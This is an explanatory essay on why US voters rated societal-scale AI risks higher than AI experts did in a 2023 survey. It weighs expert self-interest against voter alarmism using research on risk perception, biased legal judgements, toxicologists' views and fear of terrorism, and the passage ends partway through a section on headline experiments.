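# Whether expert optimism or voter alarmism explains the gap in estimates of AI risk

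## The 2023 survey of AI experts and US voters

Estimates of AI risk are judgements of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a given harm and how much damage that harm would do. The harms range from misinformation and systemic bias to the collapse of civilisation. Most have no record of past cases to count, so a government that wants a figure has to ask people for one, and the answer depends a good deal on whom it asks.

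*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of AI experts and registered US voters about 18 societal-scale AI risks. Overall, voters rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did. The risk gap is the public's estimate of an AI risk minus the experts' estimate of the same risk, so it was positive overall for both likelihood and damage.

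Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap. The experts might have played down risks that they may be causing, or the voters might have been alarmed by emotive topics such as terrorism. The researchers called the cause "indeterminate".

### The two accounts

On the first account, expert minimisation, the experts' estimates are too low because their work, income or standing gives them reason to play risks down. An AI expert here is anyone a study counts as one, usually an author of AI papers. Such people often have careers tied to AI, so rating its dangers highly means admitting something uncomfortable about their own jobs. This need not involve dishonesty, since a researcher may sincerely find the reassuring arguments more persuasive than an outsider would.

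According to the second account, voter alarmism, the public's estimates are too high because people overestimate the risk from topics with high emotive salience. Emotive salience is the degree to which a topic comes readily to mind and arouses fear. Terrorism has a lot of it, while a slow decline in the quality of public information probably has less, though it could do as much harm.

Each account includes a claim about the direction of an error (experts too low, voters too high) and a claim about its cause. Experts' estimates could be too low for reasons unrelated to self-interest, for instance because most experts work on narrow technical problems and seldom think about how criminals might use the results. Voters' estimates could be too high because they use the slider to register concern. So proof that experts had underestimated a risk would not show that they were minimising it, and the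 same goes for voters and alarmism. Both accounts could also be true, since experts may understate risks while voters exaggerate them.

Which group officials believe can matter a good deal. Slovic, in *The Psychology of risk*, describes an older case from the US Environmental Protection Agency, where most of the budget went to hazardous waste, primarily because the public regarded cleaning up contaminated sites as one of the country's most serious environmental priorities. The agency's technical experts thought other hazards deserved the money more, and experts rated indoor air pollution, for example, as a more serious health risk than the public did. Harsh critics of the public's perceptions called such spending irrational. Their criticism assumes that the experts judged the risks correctly, which is the point in dispute over AI.

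### What the survey asked and found

The survey sample consisted of 118 experts who completed it and 396 voters who remained after exclusions. The two groups reached the survey in different ways and differ in more than their knowledge of AI (see the later section on sampling and question wording). Respondents judged 18 scenarios, which the researchers had sorted into seven classes of risk. These included misuse and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

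For every scenario, respondents used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate the likelihood of the harm and its impact, meaning how bad it would be if it happened. Asking for the two separately is a strength of the design. Much earlier research asked people to rate "risk" as a single quantity, so each respondent could decide how much the word meant probability and how much it meant severity, dread or unfairness.

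The time horizon was looser, at "a decade or two". If a harm is equally likely to occur in every year and has a 20% chance of occurring within ten years, its chance over twenty years is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. Two people with identical beliefs could set their sliders 16 points apart because one had ten years in mind and the other twenty. If voters on average pictured a longer period than experts, part of the risk gap on likelihood would come from that difference rather than from disagreement about AI.

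Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarised the differences as regression coefficients, which measure how much higher voters' answers were than experts' after controlling for the model's other variables. The coefficient was 0.306 for likelihood and 0.649 for impact. For misuse, the gap was 0.595 larger on impact and 0.319 larger on likelihood. For existential risks, it was 0.656 larger on likelihood.

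The paper does not state what scale these numbers are on. Read as fractions of the slider's length, the general impact gap and the extra gap for misuse would add up to 1.24, which is more than the whole slider. The numbers may instead be differences in log-odds, the logarithm of an event's odds (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not). The team used beta regression, which is designed for answers between 0 and 1, and fitted it with the R package brms. According to the brms documentation's *Special Family Functions for brms Models*, the default for such models is the logit link, which puts coefficients on the log-odds scale. If the team kept the default, a coefficient *c* multiplies the experts' odds by *e* to the power *c*.

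On that reading, the general likelihood gap multiplies the odds by about 1.36. To use invented expert figures, if experts averaged 30%, voters would average about 37%. The impact gap is larger. An expert rating of 50 would correspond to a voter rating of about 66, or about 78 for misuse if the extra term adds to the general one. The likelihood gap is widest for existential risks, where the two terms together multiply the odds by about 2.6, so an expert average of 10% would correspond to a voter average of about 23%. These conversions depend on an inference about the software. The package also permits a probit link, under which the same 0.306 would turn 30% into roughly 41%. The direction of the differences and their unevenness across classes do not depend on the conversion. The section on individual topics discusses what that unevenness implies.

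Experts and voters ranked the classes of risk similarly, though they disagreed about how much to worry. Both groups also preferred international oversight of AI to governance by national authorities or companies.

Voters favoured slower AI development than experts did, but opinion seems to have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Two months earlier, the poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* had found that Americans favoured slowing development but not stopping it. These surveys put different questions to different people, so their results are not directly comparable, but the 2023 contrast between a worried public and a relaxed profession looks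 less sharp now. This does not show that the voters had been right, because a researcher who was calm in 2023 and is worried in 2026 may have been minimising the risk then, or may have responded sensibly to three years of new evidence.

### One gap, two unknown errors

The difficulty that stopped Gruetzemacher and colleagues from naming a cause is partly one of arithmetic, and it would remain with a perfect sample. Take any one scenario, and let *T* stand for its best-supported probability: the figure that a careful and disinterested person would have reached from all the evidence available in October 2023. Each group's average estimate is *T* plus that group's bias, where bias means any departure from *T*, whatever its cause:

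experts' estimate = *T* + *b*(experts)

voters' estimate = *T* + *b*(voters)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the risk gap:

risk gap = *b*(voters) − *b*(experts)

*T* cancels out, so the survey measures only the difference between the two biases. Infinitely many pairs of biases have the same difference, so the survey cannot establish the size of either one.

The risk gap does not show whether experts or voters are closer to the right figure. In a hypothetical case where experts put the chance of some AI-enabled attack at 20% and voters put it at 40%, the gap is 20 points whatever the right figure is.

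| Best-supported probability | Experts' error | Voters' error | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 20 points too high | Voters alone |
| 30% | 10 points too low | 10 points too high | Both groups equally |
| 40% | 20 points too low | none | Experts alone |
| 50% | 30 points too low | 10 points too low | Both groups, experts more so |

If the right figure is 20%, the experts were accurate and the voters overestimated the risk, which is consistent with voter alarmism. If it is 40%, the voters were accurate and the experts' low estimate needs explaining. If it is 30%, expert optimism and voter alarmism may each explain half of the gap. People tend to overlook the possibility that it is 50%, in which case even the voters, who seem alarmed, underestimated the danger, and a campaign to calm them would make their estimate less accurate.

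The right figure could also lie below both estimates. If it were 10%, experts would be 10 points too high and voters 30 points too high, and an account on which experts play down the risk would be wrong about the direction of their error. Comparing the two groups cannot reveal errors they share, and research on other hazards suggests that such errors do occur. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes a study of students and life insurance underwriters, who assess mortality professionally. Both groups estimated how often various potentially lethal events occur and how often they kill. Both got the order of the events roughly right, but systematically overestimated the figures in a similar way. The students did no worse than the underwriters on these direct estimates. The underwriters were better at judging how many times more likely one event was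 than another to cause death, though both groups understated the differences. Without the actual death rates, someone comparing the direct estimates might well have taken the groups' rough agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Surveying more people would measure the risk gap more precisely, but it would not help determine how much of the gap comes from expert optimism and how much from voter alarmism. Suppose that individual answers on a slider typically differ from their group's average by about 25 points. With 118 experts and 396 voters, the random error in the difference between the two averages would be about 2.6 points for a single question. Quadrupling the number of people in both groups would halve that error.

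More scenarios would not settle the question either. With 18 scenarios and two groups, there are 36 average estimates of likelihood, but 18 unknown values of *T* and 36 unknown biases. Even under the strong simplifying assumption that each group has a single bias across all scenarios, the 36 averages cannot determine the 20 remaining unknowns. Raising every *T* by five percentage points and lowering both biases by five leaves all 36 predicted averages unchanged, so the survey's figures fit both versions equally well. The same is true of equal and opposite shifts on the log-odds scale.

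The similar rankings of risk classes therefore cannot show which explanation is right either. We would expect them if both groups ordered the risks correctly, whether voters overestimated or experts underestimated every risk by roughly the same amount.

To learn more, researchers need evidence from outside the comparison between the groups. They could measure each group's error directly by asking about a hazard whose true frequency is known. The underwriter study used mortality statistics for this, but most of the 18 scenarios have no comparable data. Researchers could also run an experiment that changes one suspected cause of bias, such as how fearful the wording is, and keeps everything else the same.

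Research on risk perception gives surprisingly little support for siding with experts when there is no yardstick, though doing so is reasonable in many fields. In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (2001), Rowe and Wright reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared the two kinds of judgement and found little evidence that the experts' were more accurate. This mostly reflects missing evidence. In the studies that Wright and colleagues later reviewed, experts generally saw less risk than the public, as in the AI survey, but almost none of the researchers had checked either group's judgements against actual frequencies. By their account, the accepted view that experts judge risk better came from one 1985 study, in which the ratings of 15 experts tracked annual deaths from 30 hazards much more closely than lay ratings did (a correlation of 0.92, against 0.50 to 0.62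 for three lay groups). That study asked participants to rate "risk" without making clear that deaths were the standard, and its experts, unusually, rated 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than the lay groups did.

Wright and colleagues also argue that experts learn to judge probabilities well when they get regular feedback on their judgements, as weather forecasters do, but have little to learn from in a case like AI, where the hazardous event happens rarely or never. Their example is the British experts who, in the early 1990s, made poor predictions of how many people would die from eating beef infected with "mad cow disease". Expertise in building AI systems is therefore not by itself evidence of skill in estimating how often those systems will lead to disaster, though this doesn't show that the AI experts were wrong in 2023.

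### Why impact ratings are harder still to call wrong

If a scenario describes a specific event within a specific period, estimates of its likelihood can be checked against whether it happens, and over many such scenarios we can see whose estimates were more accurate. Ratings of impact can't be checked in the same way, because how bad someone thinks an event would be depends partly on what they care about.

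Slovic illustrates the point with a case in which nobody disputes the facts. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. A national planner who needs a certain amount of coal has reason to prefer the first measure, and a union leader the second. Even a simple count of deaths involves a choice, because it gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at 15, while a measure of lost life expectancy gives more weight to the younger death.

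Experts and the public appear to judge risk differently. In the research that Slovic summarises, experts tended to equate risk with expected deaths, while lay people also gave weight to dread, the potential for catastrophe, whether those exposed had any control, and the threat to future generations. A voter and an expert could therefore agree on everything an AI-assisted terrorist attack would do, including how many people it would kill, and still rate its risk 30 points apart without either making a mistake. The expert might count only the deaths and set the slider at 40, while the voter might also consider the fear that would follow and the sense that the victims had no say, and set it at 70.

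In terms of the earlier equations, impact has no single *T* that holds for both groups. Each group has its own, the rating that its members would give if they were fully informed and judged by their own values, and the risk gap becomes

risk gap = [*T*(voters) − *T*(experts)] + [*b*(voters) − *b*(experts)]

The first bracket is a difference in values and the second is a difference in error, and the survey measures only their sum. In the 2023 results, the general coefficient for impact was about twice the one for likelihood. Much of what looks like alarm or complacency may therefore be in the impact ratings, where those words are hardest to apply.

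Slovic goes further in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), where he holds that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". If that were true of likelihood as well as impact, it would make little sense to ask which group was mistaken. But his own evidence points to a limit. He reports that lay people give answers somewhat like the technical estimates when asked specifically for annual deaths, and differ more from experts when asked about "risk" in general. Separate questions about likelihood and impact should therefore remove some of the confusion, though perhaps not all, since a respondent who dreads an outcome may set both sliders higher. Impact ratings can also be mistaken. Someone who rates a cyberattack at 90 because they believe the power would stay off for a year, when engineers could restore it in a week, has made a factual error and would presumably lower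 the rating on learning of it.

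## How self-interest could lower experts' estimates

If self-interest lowers experts' estimates, a researcher's job, income or standing must somehow affect the number he or she picks on a slider. People who suspect experts of bias can have quite different explanations of how this happens. The explanations differ on whether the expert believes the low figure, which affects what anyone could do about the bias.

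### Which low estimates are sincere

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to suit one's interests without noticing. A researcher might read an argument that language models will help criminals write malicious software, dislike the conclusion, look hard for a flaw, and drop the argument when she finds one. She might then accept a reassuring argument of about the same quality after a quicker read. After a few years of this, she would know many objections to the worrying arguments and hardly any to the reassuring ones, and her low estimate would be sincere. Loyalty can have a similar effect even when no money is involved. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students counted the fouls in a football game between their universities. Students from each university counted fewer fouls by their own team than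 students from the other university did.

Self-selection can lower experts' average estimate even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose half of a class of 100 computer science students think AI has a 10% chance of causing some disaster and the other half think 30%. The class average is 20%. If 40 of the calmer students go into AI research but only 20 of the worried ones do, the new researchers' average is about 17%, although nobody has changed their mind. Whether the researchers are less accurate than the class depends on whether the students who stayed away were right. Self-selection can also raise the average, since some people enter the field because they fear AI and want to make it safer.

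Employers and funders can influence an expert without giving any instructions. A company researcher may notice that colleagues with alarming results get duller projects, or a professor may depend on a technology firm for computing power. Some people in that position will say less than they believe, and others will gradually come to believe what it is convenient to say. Merely believing that one side hired them seems to sway forensic psychologists, who also estimate risks. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling civil lawsuits, reports that psychological experts who believe the prosecution hired them give criminal defendants higher risk scores than experts who believe the defence did, even with the same case facts.

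An expert who privately puts a risk at 30% might say 15%, perhaps to discourage regulation. Such deliberate understatement is probably a weak explanation of the 2023 survey's results. With 118 experts, one person who lowered an answer by 15 points would have moved the experts' average by about an eighth of a point, so nobody had much to gain. An expert who testifies by name before a legislature has a better reason to understate the risk.

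If most low estimates are sincere, asking experts to be honest will not raise them, and neither will a promise of confidentiality.

### Experiments that assign people a side

Researchers can learn little about what causes such biases by observing professionals at work, because professionals often choose their side. A lawyer who expects her client to win may have taken the case for that reason. Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues avoided this problem by assigning sides at random.

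In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, participants played the two parties to a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages, drawn from a real Texas case, and knew that the other side had them too. Each participant then guessed how much a judge who had read the material had awarded. On average, the plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as the defendants'. Roles were assigned at random, so self-selection cannot explain the difference. Bluffing is also an unlikely explanation, because participants earned a reward for guessing close to the real award of $30,560, though in the version Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the reward was only one dollar for coming within $5,000.

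*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) reports an experiment that varied when people learned their roles. Some knew their side before they read the case. Others read it and made their guesses first, then learned their side just before they bargained over a settlement. The pairs who read the case without knowing their side were more likely to settle. Autor explains that the timing should matter because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also conclude from their experiments that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. Most AI researchers presumably resemble the participants who knew their side from the start, because they chose their career before they had thought much about how AI might cause a disaster.

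The team later tried to remove the bias in an experiment with 98 MBA students. Some pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own case after reading it. In the 26 pairs who did not list weaknesses, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, and 65% of the pairs settled. In the 23 pairs who did, the average difference was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size, and 96% settled. In earlier work, the researchers had only told participants about the bias, which changed nothing. Participants expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

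Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions, which told plaintiffs that awards often fall below their expectations and defendants that awards often exceed theirs. Participants could have adjusted their guesses because they thought they were expected to. But the result fits the idea that people with a stake neglect evidence available to them. It also suggests that we should take little comfort when AI experts say they know about their conflict of interest and have allowed for it.

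The $21,783 difference is more than a fifth of the sum in dispute, and it appeared among people who had only just received their roles. But it combines two opposite biases. If both were equally large, each role shifted the guesses by about $11,000, or 11% of the claim. A survey of AI risk compares experts with a public that hasn't been given the opposing role, so if a lawsuit is any guide to AI, we should expect a bias closer to the smaller figure.

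Students in a mock lawsuit are in a very different position from people with careers in AI, but similar biases appear elsewhere. Stark and Milyavsky, who ran an experiment of this kind with 468 law students, cite earlier evidence that practising lawyers also make self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a client. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2012) describe a study in which participants with assigned roles gave their own verdicts after learning that the judge had already decided the case. Their verdicts still leaned towards their side even though they had no judge left to persuade, which suggests that they believed them. *More Than a Feelin'* describes how law students randomly assigned to a side in mock appeals came to think that both the evidence and the moral value of the arguments strongly favoured that side.

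### Toxicologists and nuclear scientists by employer

Surveys of working experts lack random assignment, but they concern real careers. The best known are the "intuitive toxicology" surveys. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published the first article on them in 1992, which compared toxicologists with the public. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version by Neil (formerly Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic, reports answers from 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did.

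The researchers repeated the survey with 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993 and 312 British ones in 1994, which Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, and Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, report. Two of the statements in the questionnaires are worth comparing. One said in general terms that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The other said that if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. These are the percentages who agreed:

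| Employer | Canada, general statement | Canada, cancer statement | Britain, general statement | Britain, cancer statement | US, cancer statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 68.2% | 42.1% | 51.7% | 29.7% | 22% |
| Universities | 71.7% | 58.3% | 36.9% | 39.3% | 48.9% |
| Government | 68.4% | 56.4% | 50.0% | 35.2% | 52.7% |

In Canada, toxicologists trusted animal tests about equally wherever they worked. But when a test found cancer, agreement that the tests could be trusted fell by 26 points in industry and by 12 or 13 points elsewhere. In Britain, it fell by 22 points in industry and rose slightly in universities. We would expect this from motivated reasoning, since industry toxicologists appear to trust animal tests less when the results are bad for business.

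There is also an innocent explanation. In the British survey, 85.5% of all the toxicologists agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans because some cancers arise from effects that occur only at high doses. People who believe this can trust animal tests in general and distrust their positive cancer results without contradicting themselves. Industry's toxicologists had more experience of testing, so perhaps they knew the problem better.

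Slovic and colleagues warned in the Canadian paper that people with different employers also differed in too many other ways for them to separate the causes. Each Canadian category also had only 37 to 60 people, so the 16-point difference between industry and universities on the cancer statement could be due to chance. In the British survey, the respondents' sex could explain only part of the gap. Women, who tended to see more risk, made up 38.1% of the university group and 22.9% of the industry group. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to agree with the cancer statement, their larger share of the university group would produce a gap of only about 3 points, and the actual gap was nearly 10.

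Financial interest alone explains less well which hazards the British groups disagreed on. University toxicologists were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to call prescription drugs and workplace chemicals a moderate or high risk, as we'd expect if people in industry were going easy on their employers' products. But the difference was also over 15 points for alcohol, suntanning and nuclear power, in which a drug or chemical company has no obvious stake. A generally relaxed attitude to risk seems to explain that better, since it might make people more willing both to join industry and to give low ratings. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic holds that scientists' worldviews and values influence their judgements of risk, particularly at the limits of their expertise. The Canadian data fit this, as toxicologists who rated nuclear power as risky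 tended to rate street drugs as risky too, with a correlation of 0.32.

*Judgments of Chemical Risks* (Mertz, Slovic and Purchase, 1998) surveyed 19 senior managers of a major British chemical company, who presumably had more to lose than most toxicologists. They saw less risk than members of the British Toxicological Society did, as expert minimisation predicts. Yet their views were similar to those of toxicologists in both industry and government, and government toxicologists have no commercial stake in chemicals. The sample is also too small to settle much, and all the managers came from one firm.

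*Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993), a larger study of 1,011 scientists and engineers, addresses one of these difficulties. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, so a comparison by employer could mislead if life scientists were also more common in universities. But the differences between employers remained after the study accounted for field. Scientists in universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than business consultants or scientists in federal organisations and private laboratories. The division within government is suggestive because each level had an interest that matched its scientists' views. The federal government was responsible for disposing of the most dangerous waste, and the states were where it would go. Self-selection remains possible, since a scientist who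 distrusts nuclear power is unlikely to apply to a laboratory that works on it.

### Nanotechnology, where scientists worried more

Scientists sometimes see more risk in their own technology than the public does. For *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked 1,015 US adults and 363 widely cited nanotechnology scientists and engineers identically worded questions about the technology in mid-2007. The scientists were more optimistic about the benefits. The public was more worried about five of the seven possible drawbacks: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, job losses and self-replicating robots. The scientists were more worried about the other two, pollution and new health problems.

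The scientists worried more than the public about pollution and illness, which is hard to explain if experts play down risks to protect themselves. The scientists' own materials might cause those two harms directly, while terrorist use would be someone else's crime. If scientists were protecting themselves, we would expect them to worry least about pollution and illness.

Scheufele and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a debate in scientific and policy circles about the lack of research on nanotechnology's risks, which received little media attention. The public may therefore have been unusually calm, in which case scientists could have been more worried than the public and still not worried enough. So the study does not rule out that self-interest lowered scientists' estimates somewhat. But if it did, the effect was too weak to hide what they had learned about the hazards, which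 limits how much expert minimisation can explain.

### Incentives to exaggerate

Self-interest could also lead AI experts to overstate the danger, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. In September 2026, some current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic spoke publicly of a real risk of human extinction. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) then remarked that some cynics could see why leading AI companies would want to talk up their technology's power ahead of likely stock market listings. The article raises a possible motive but offers no evidence that anyone inflated an estimate.

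Safety researchers have their own incentive to stress danger, because funders are unlikely to pay for protection against a risk they think is small. The nanotechnology survey provides an indirect sign of this. In ASU News' *Nanotech's impacts worry scientists*, Corley warned that the public's lack of information could undermine support for federal funding, particularly for research that the public sees as less risky. If that is right, scientists who want money to study a hazard have a reason to emphasize it.

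Regulation can also give established companies a reason to stress danger. A licence that costs $10 million is a minor expense for a firm with $10 billion in revenue but may bankrupt a start-up, so a large developer could profit from rules that public fear makes possible. This incentive doesn't show that any firm has raised its estimates for that reason.

The lawsuit experiments support the general point, since the plaintiffs stood to gain from a large award and made the higher guesses. A researcher whose salary depends on AI being dangerous is probably as prone to motivated reasoning as one whose salary depends on it being safe.

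Those who think experts minimise AI risk can reply that few of the experts in surveys stand to gain from alarm. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations and had no stock market listing to promote. Asked for the one thing that worried them most about AI, about 3% named existential risk and 5% named hype. If researchers were using talk of catastrophe to advertise their own power, they would probably have answered differently.

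The incentive to exaggerate also applies only to some harms. A warning that a system might outwit humanity is in a way flattering to its makers, but a warning that it leaks medical records or rejects qualified job applicants only makes the product look bad. Self-interest could therefore raise a company researcher's estimates of the most dramatic risks and lower their estimates of ordinary ones.

Some experts in a profession may be biased toward overestimating a risk while others are biased toward underestimating it. Suppose one expert in five gains from alarm and overestimates the risk by 20 points, while the other four underestimate it by 5 points each. The errors cancel, so the average is exactly right even though every expert is biased. This is a reason not to infer much about individual experts from their average, or about the average from individual experts.

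A more serious problem is that self-interest can be used to explain any result. If researchers take low estimates as a sign that experts are protecting their industry and high ones as a sign that they are advertising it, no survey could count against the idea. To avoid this, researchers have to say in advance which experts gain from low estimates, and for which harms.

### What the account predicts

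If self-interest lowers estimates, experts with more at stake in AI's success should give lower estimates than experts with the same field and experience but less at stake. Researchers would need to analyse people who work on AI safety separately, since their interests may favour higher estimates. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that we should be sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake, and they found some differences by employer. Based on the toxicology and nuclear surveys, we would expect modest differences of this kind, though self-selection would also produce them.

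The account also predicts that the risk gap will be widest on harms that developers cause. Experts criticise their own profession when they say that AI systems are likely to discriminate against job applicants, or that a company is likely to lose control of its own system. They can rate terrorist use of AI as likely without criticising their profession. The boundary between harms caused by developers and harms caused by others is not always clear, because a developer who releases a model without safeguards bears some responsibility for what criminals do with it.

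The researchers' free-text answers fit this prediction only loosely. Nearly 25% of them mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which are things users do. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a familiar tendency to treat a technology and its creators as neutral and its uses as the problem. They contrast it with a smaller number of worries about the technology or the people behind it, such as hype, poor performance, concentrated power, unexplainable models, the profit motive and the sourcing of training data. But the difference is slight, because those six categories add up to about 21%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. Two thirds of the researchers also thought that the creators of AI systems should answer for what those systems do in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers want to shift the blame.

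## How frightening topics could raise voters' estimates

The voter alarmism explanation requires that fear, or something close to it, changes the number a voter picks. Psychologists have described several ways this could happen. Some would make voters overestimate how likely a harm is. Others would make voters care more about the harm without changing how likely they think it is, which isn't a mistake about probability.

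### Availability, dread and probability neglect

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman named this shortcut in their 1973 article *Availability*. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names, with either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. The shortcut usually works, because common things are easy to recall, but it fails when fame or news coverage makes rare things memorable.

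A voter who reads a scenario about AI-assisted terrorism can remember real attacks and dozens of films, which could make the scenario seem more likely. Availability could also lower experts' estimates, since a researcher who has spent the week watching a model fail at simple tasks will find it easy to think of AI as incompetent.

Outside the laboratory, the effect of availability can be small. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) analysed a November 2001 survey of 973 Americans. People who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, where reminders of the attack were everywhere, gave higher estimates of their own terrorism-related risks. But the correlation was only about 0.1, so distance accounted for about 1% of the variation. Even this small difference may not have been bias, since it was reasonable to think that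 terrorists might attack New York again.

Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* summarised studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on characteristics such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether scientists understand the danger. Most of these characteristics fell into two clusters, which Slovic called dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk combined the feeling of dread with lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covered hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. Lay people rated the hazards they dreaded as riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly. Nuclear power scored high on both clusters, and many AI scenarios presumably would too.

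Some evidence suggests that familiarity affects fear of AI. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that in a national survey by Chapman University in California, people who used AI a lot worried about it less. The programme's correspondent could not tell from the data whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already like technology use AI more.

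Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to its probability. He called this probability neglect. He drew on a 2001 experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, in which people said what they would pay to avoid losing $20 or to avoid a painful electric shock. As the chance of the bad outcome rose from 1% to 99%, the median offer rose from $1 to $18 for the lost money, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

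Someone who neglects probability could accurately put the chance of an AI-assisted attack at 2% and still demand as much protection as if it were 40%. So we should expect probability neglect to affect voters' policy preferences more than their estimates of likelihood. It would raise those estimates only if voters used the slider to show how awful they thought the outcome would be.

### Experiments on fear of terrorism

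Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. On average, people offered $14.12 for a policy covering death from terrorism and $12.03 for one covering death from any cause. The second policy pays out whenever the first one does, and in other cases too, so it can't be worth less. People who considered all causes of death apparently didn't think of terrorism, or gave it less weight than it got when the policy named it.

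The two-dollar difference is weak evidence, and fear may not be the main reason for it. People also offered $10.31 for a policy that covered only mechanical failure unrelated to terrorism. The offers for the two narrow policies add up to $24.43, about twice the offer for the policy that covered everything. Mechanical failure is a fairly dull cause of death, yet people offered almost as much to insure against it as against death for "any reason". Naming any specific cause therefore seems to raise what people will pay for coverage, and an emotive cause perhaps raises it somewhat more. AI surveys that describe specific scenarios could have the same effect on everyone who reads them, including experts.

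*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) tested the effect of fear directly by making some people more afraid than others. It used the same 973 Americans as Fischhoff and colleagues' analysis of distance from New York. The survey software randomly assigned each person to a fear, anger or sadness group. The fear group wrote about what made them most afraid about the attacks, then saw a picture and heard a recording about anthrax and bioterrorism. The anger group wrote about what made them angry and saw people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks. The sadness group wrote about sadness and learned of a pregnant widow. Everyone then estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, of eight events in the next 12 months, including being hurt in a terrorist attack and catching flu.

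Fear raised the estimates and anger lowered them. People who were fearful or angry before the experiment showed the same pattern. Differences in emotion also explained 60 to 80% of the difference between men's and women's estimates. The survey asked for probabilities, so different values alone would not easily explain the frightened people's higher estimates.

The two groups might have had different information, though. A recording that warns of bioterrorism is weak evidence that bioterrorism is a threat, whereas a picture of a celebration provides little information about the chance of another attack. Earlier research makes it less likely that this fully explains the difference. Johnson and Tversky found in 1983 that reading a news story about one person's death raised people's estimates of how often others died from all sorts of causes, including causes unlike the one in the story. A report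 of a fatal fire contains no information about leukaemia, so the readers' mood more plausibly explains their higher estimates.

The type of emotion also matters. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that angry people's estimates resembled those of happy people more than those of fearful people, which they attributed to how certain and in control people feel. Voters who are angry at AI companies might therefore give lower estimates than voters who are afraid of AI, though a pollster might describe both as worried. Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005), in *Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies*, similarly distinguish anxiety, which they associate with overestimating risk, from perceiving a threat, which a person can do calmly.

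Lerner and colleagues' experiment had no group in a neutral mood, so it can't show how much of the difference came from fear raising the estimates and how much from anger lowering them. Fear also can't explain why the estimates were so high overall, because the angry group greatly overestimated the risk too, according to *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (Vedantam, 2003). The article reports that people put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20%. About 285 million people lived in the United States at the time, so 20% would have been 57 million people, which would have taken more than 15 attacks a day even if each had hurt 10,000 people.

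The same people put the average American's chance at 48%. In a representative sample, accurate estimates of personal risk would average out to the risk for the average American, so at least one of the two figures had to be wrong by a wide margin. Fischhoff and colleagues note that hundreds of studies of other risks have found that people think they are safer than others like them. AI surveys mostly ask about harm to society, which may produce higher estimates than asking people about their own risk.

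### Headlines, a lecture and a list of fears

There is less evidence about AI itself. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, to test whether talk of extinction makes people forget about harms such as bias and misinformation. The three preregistered experiments included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

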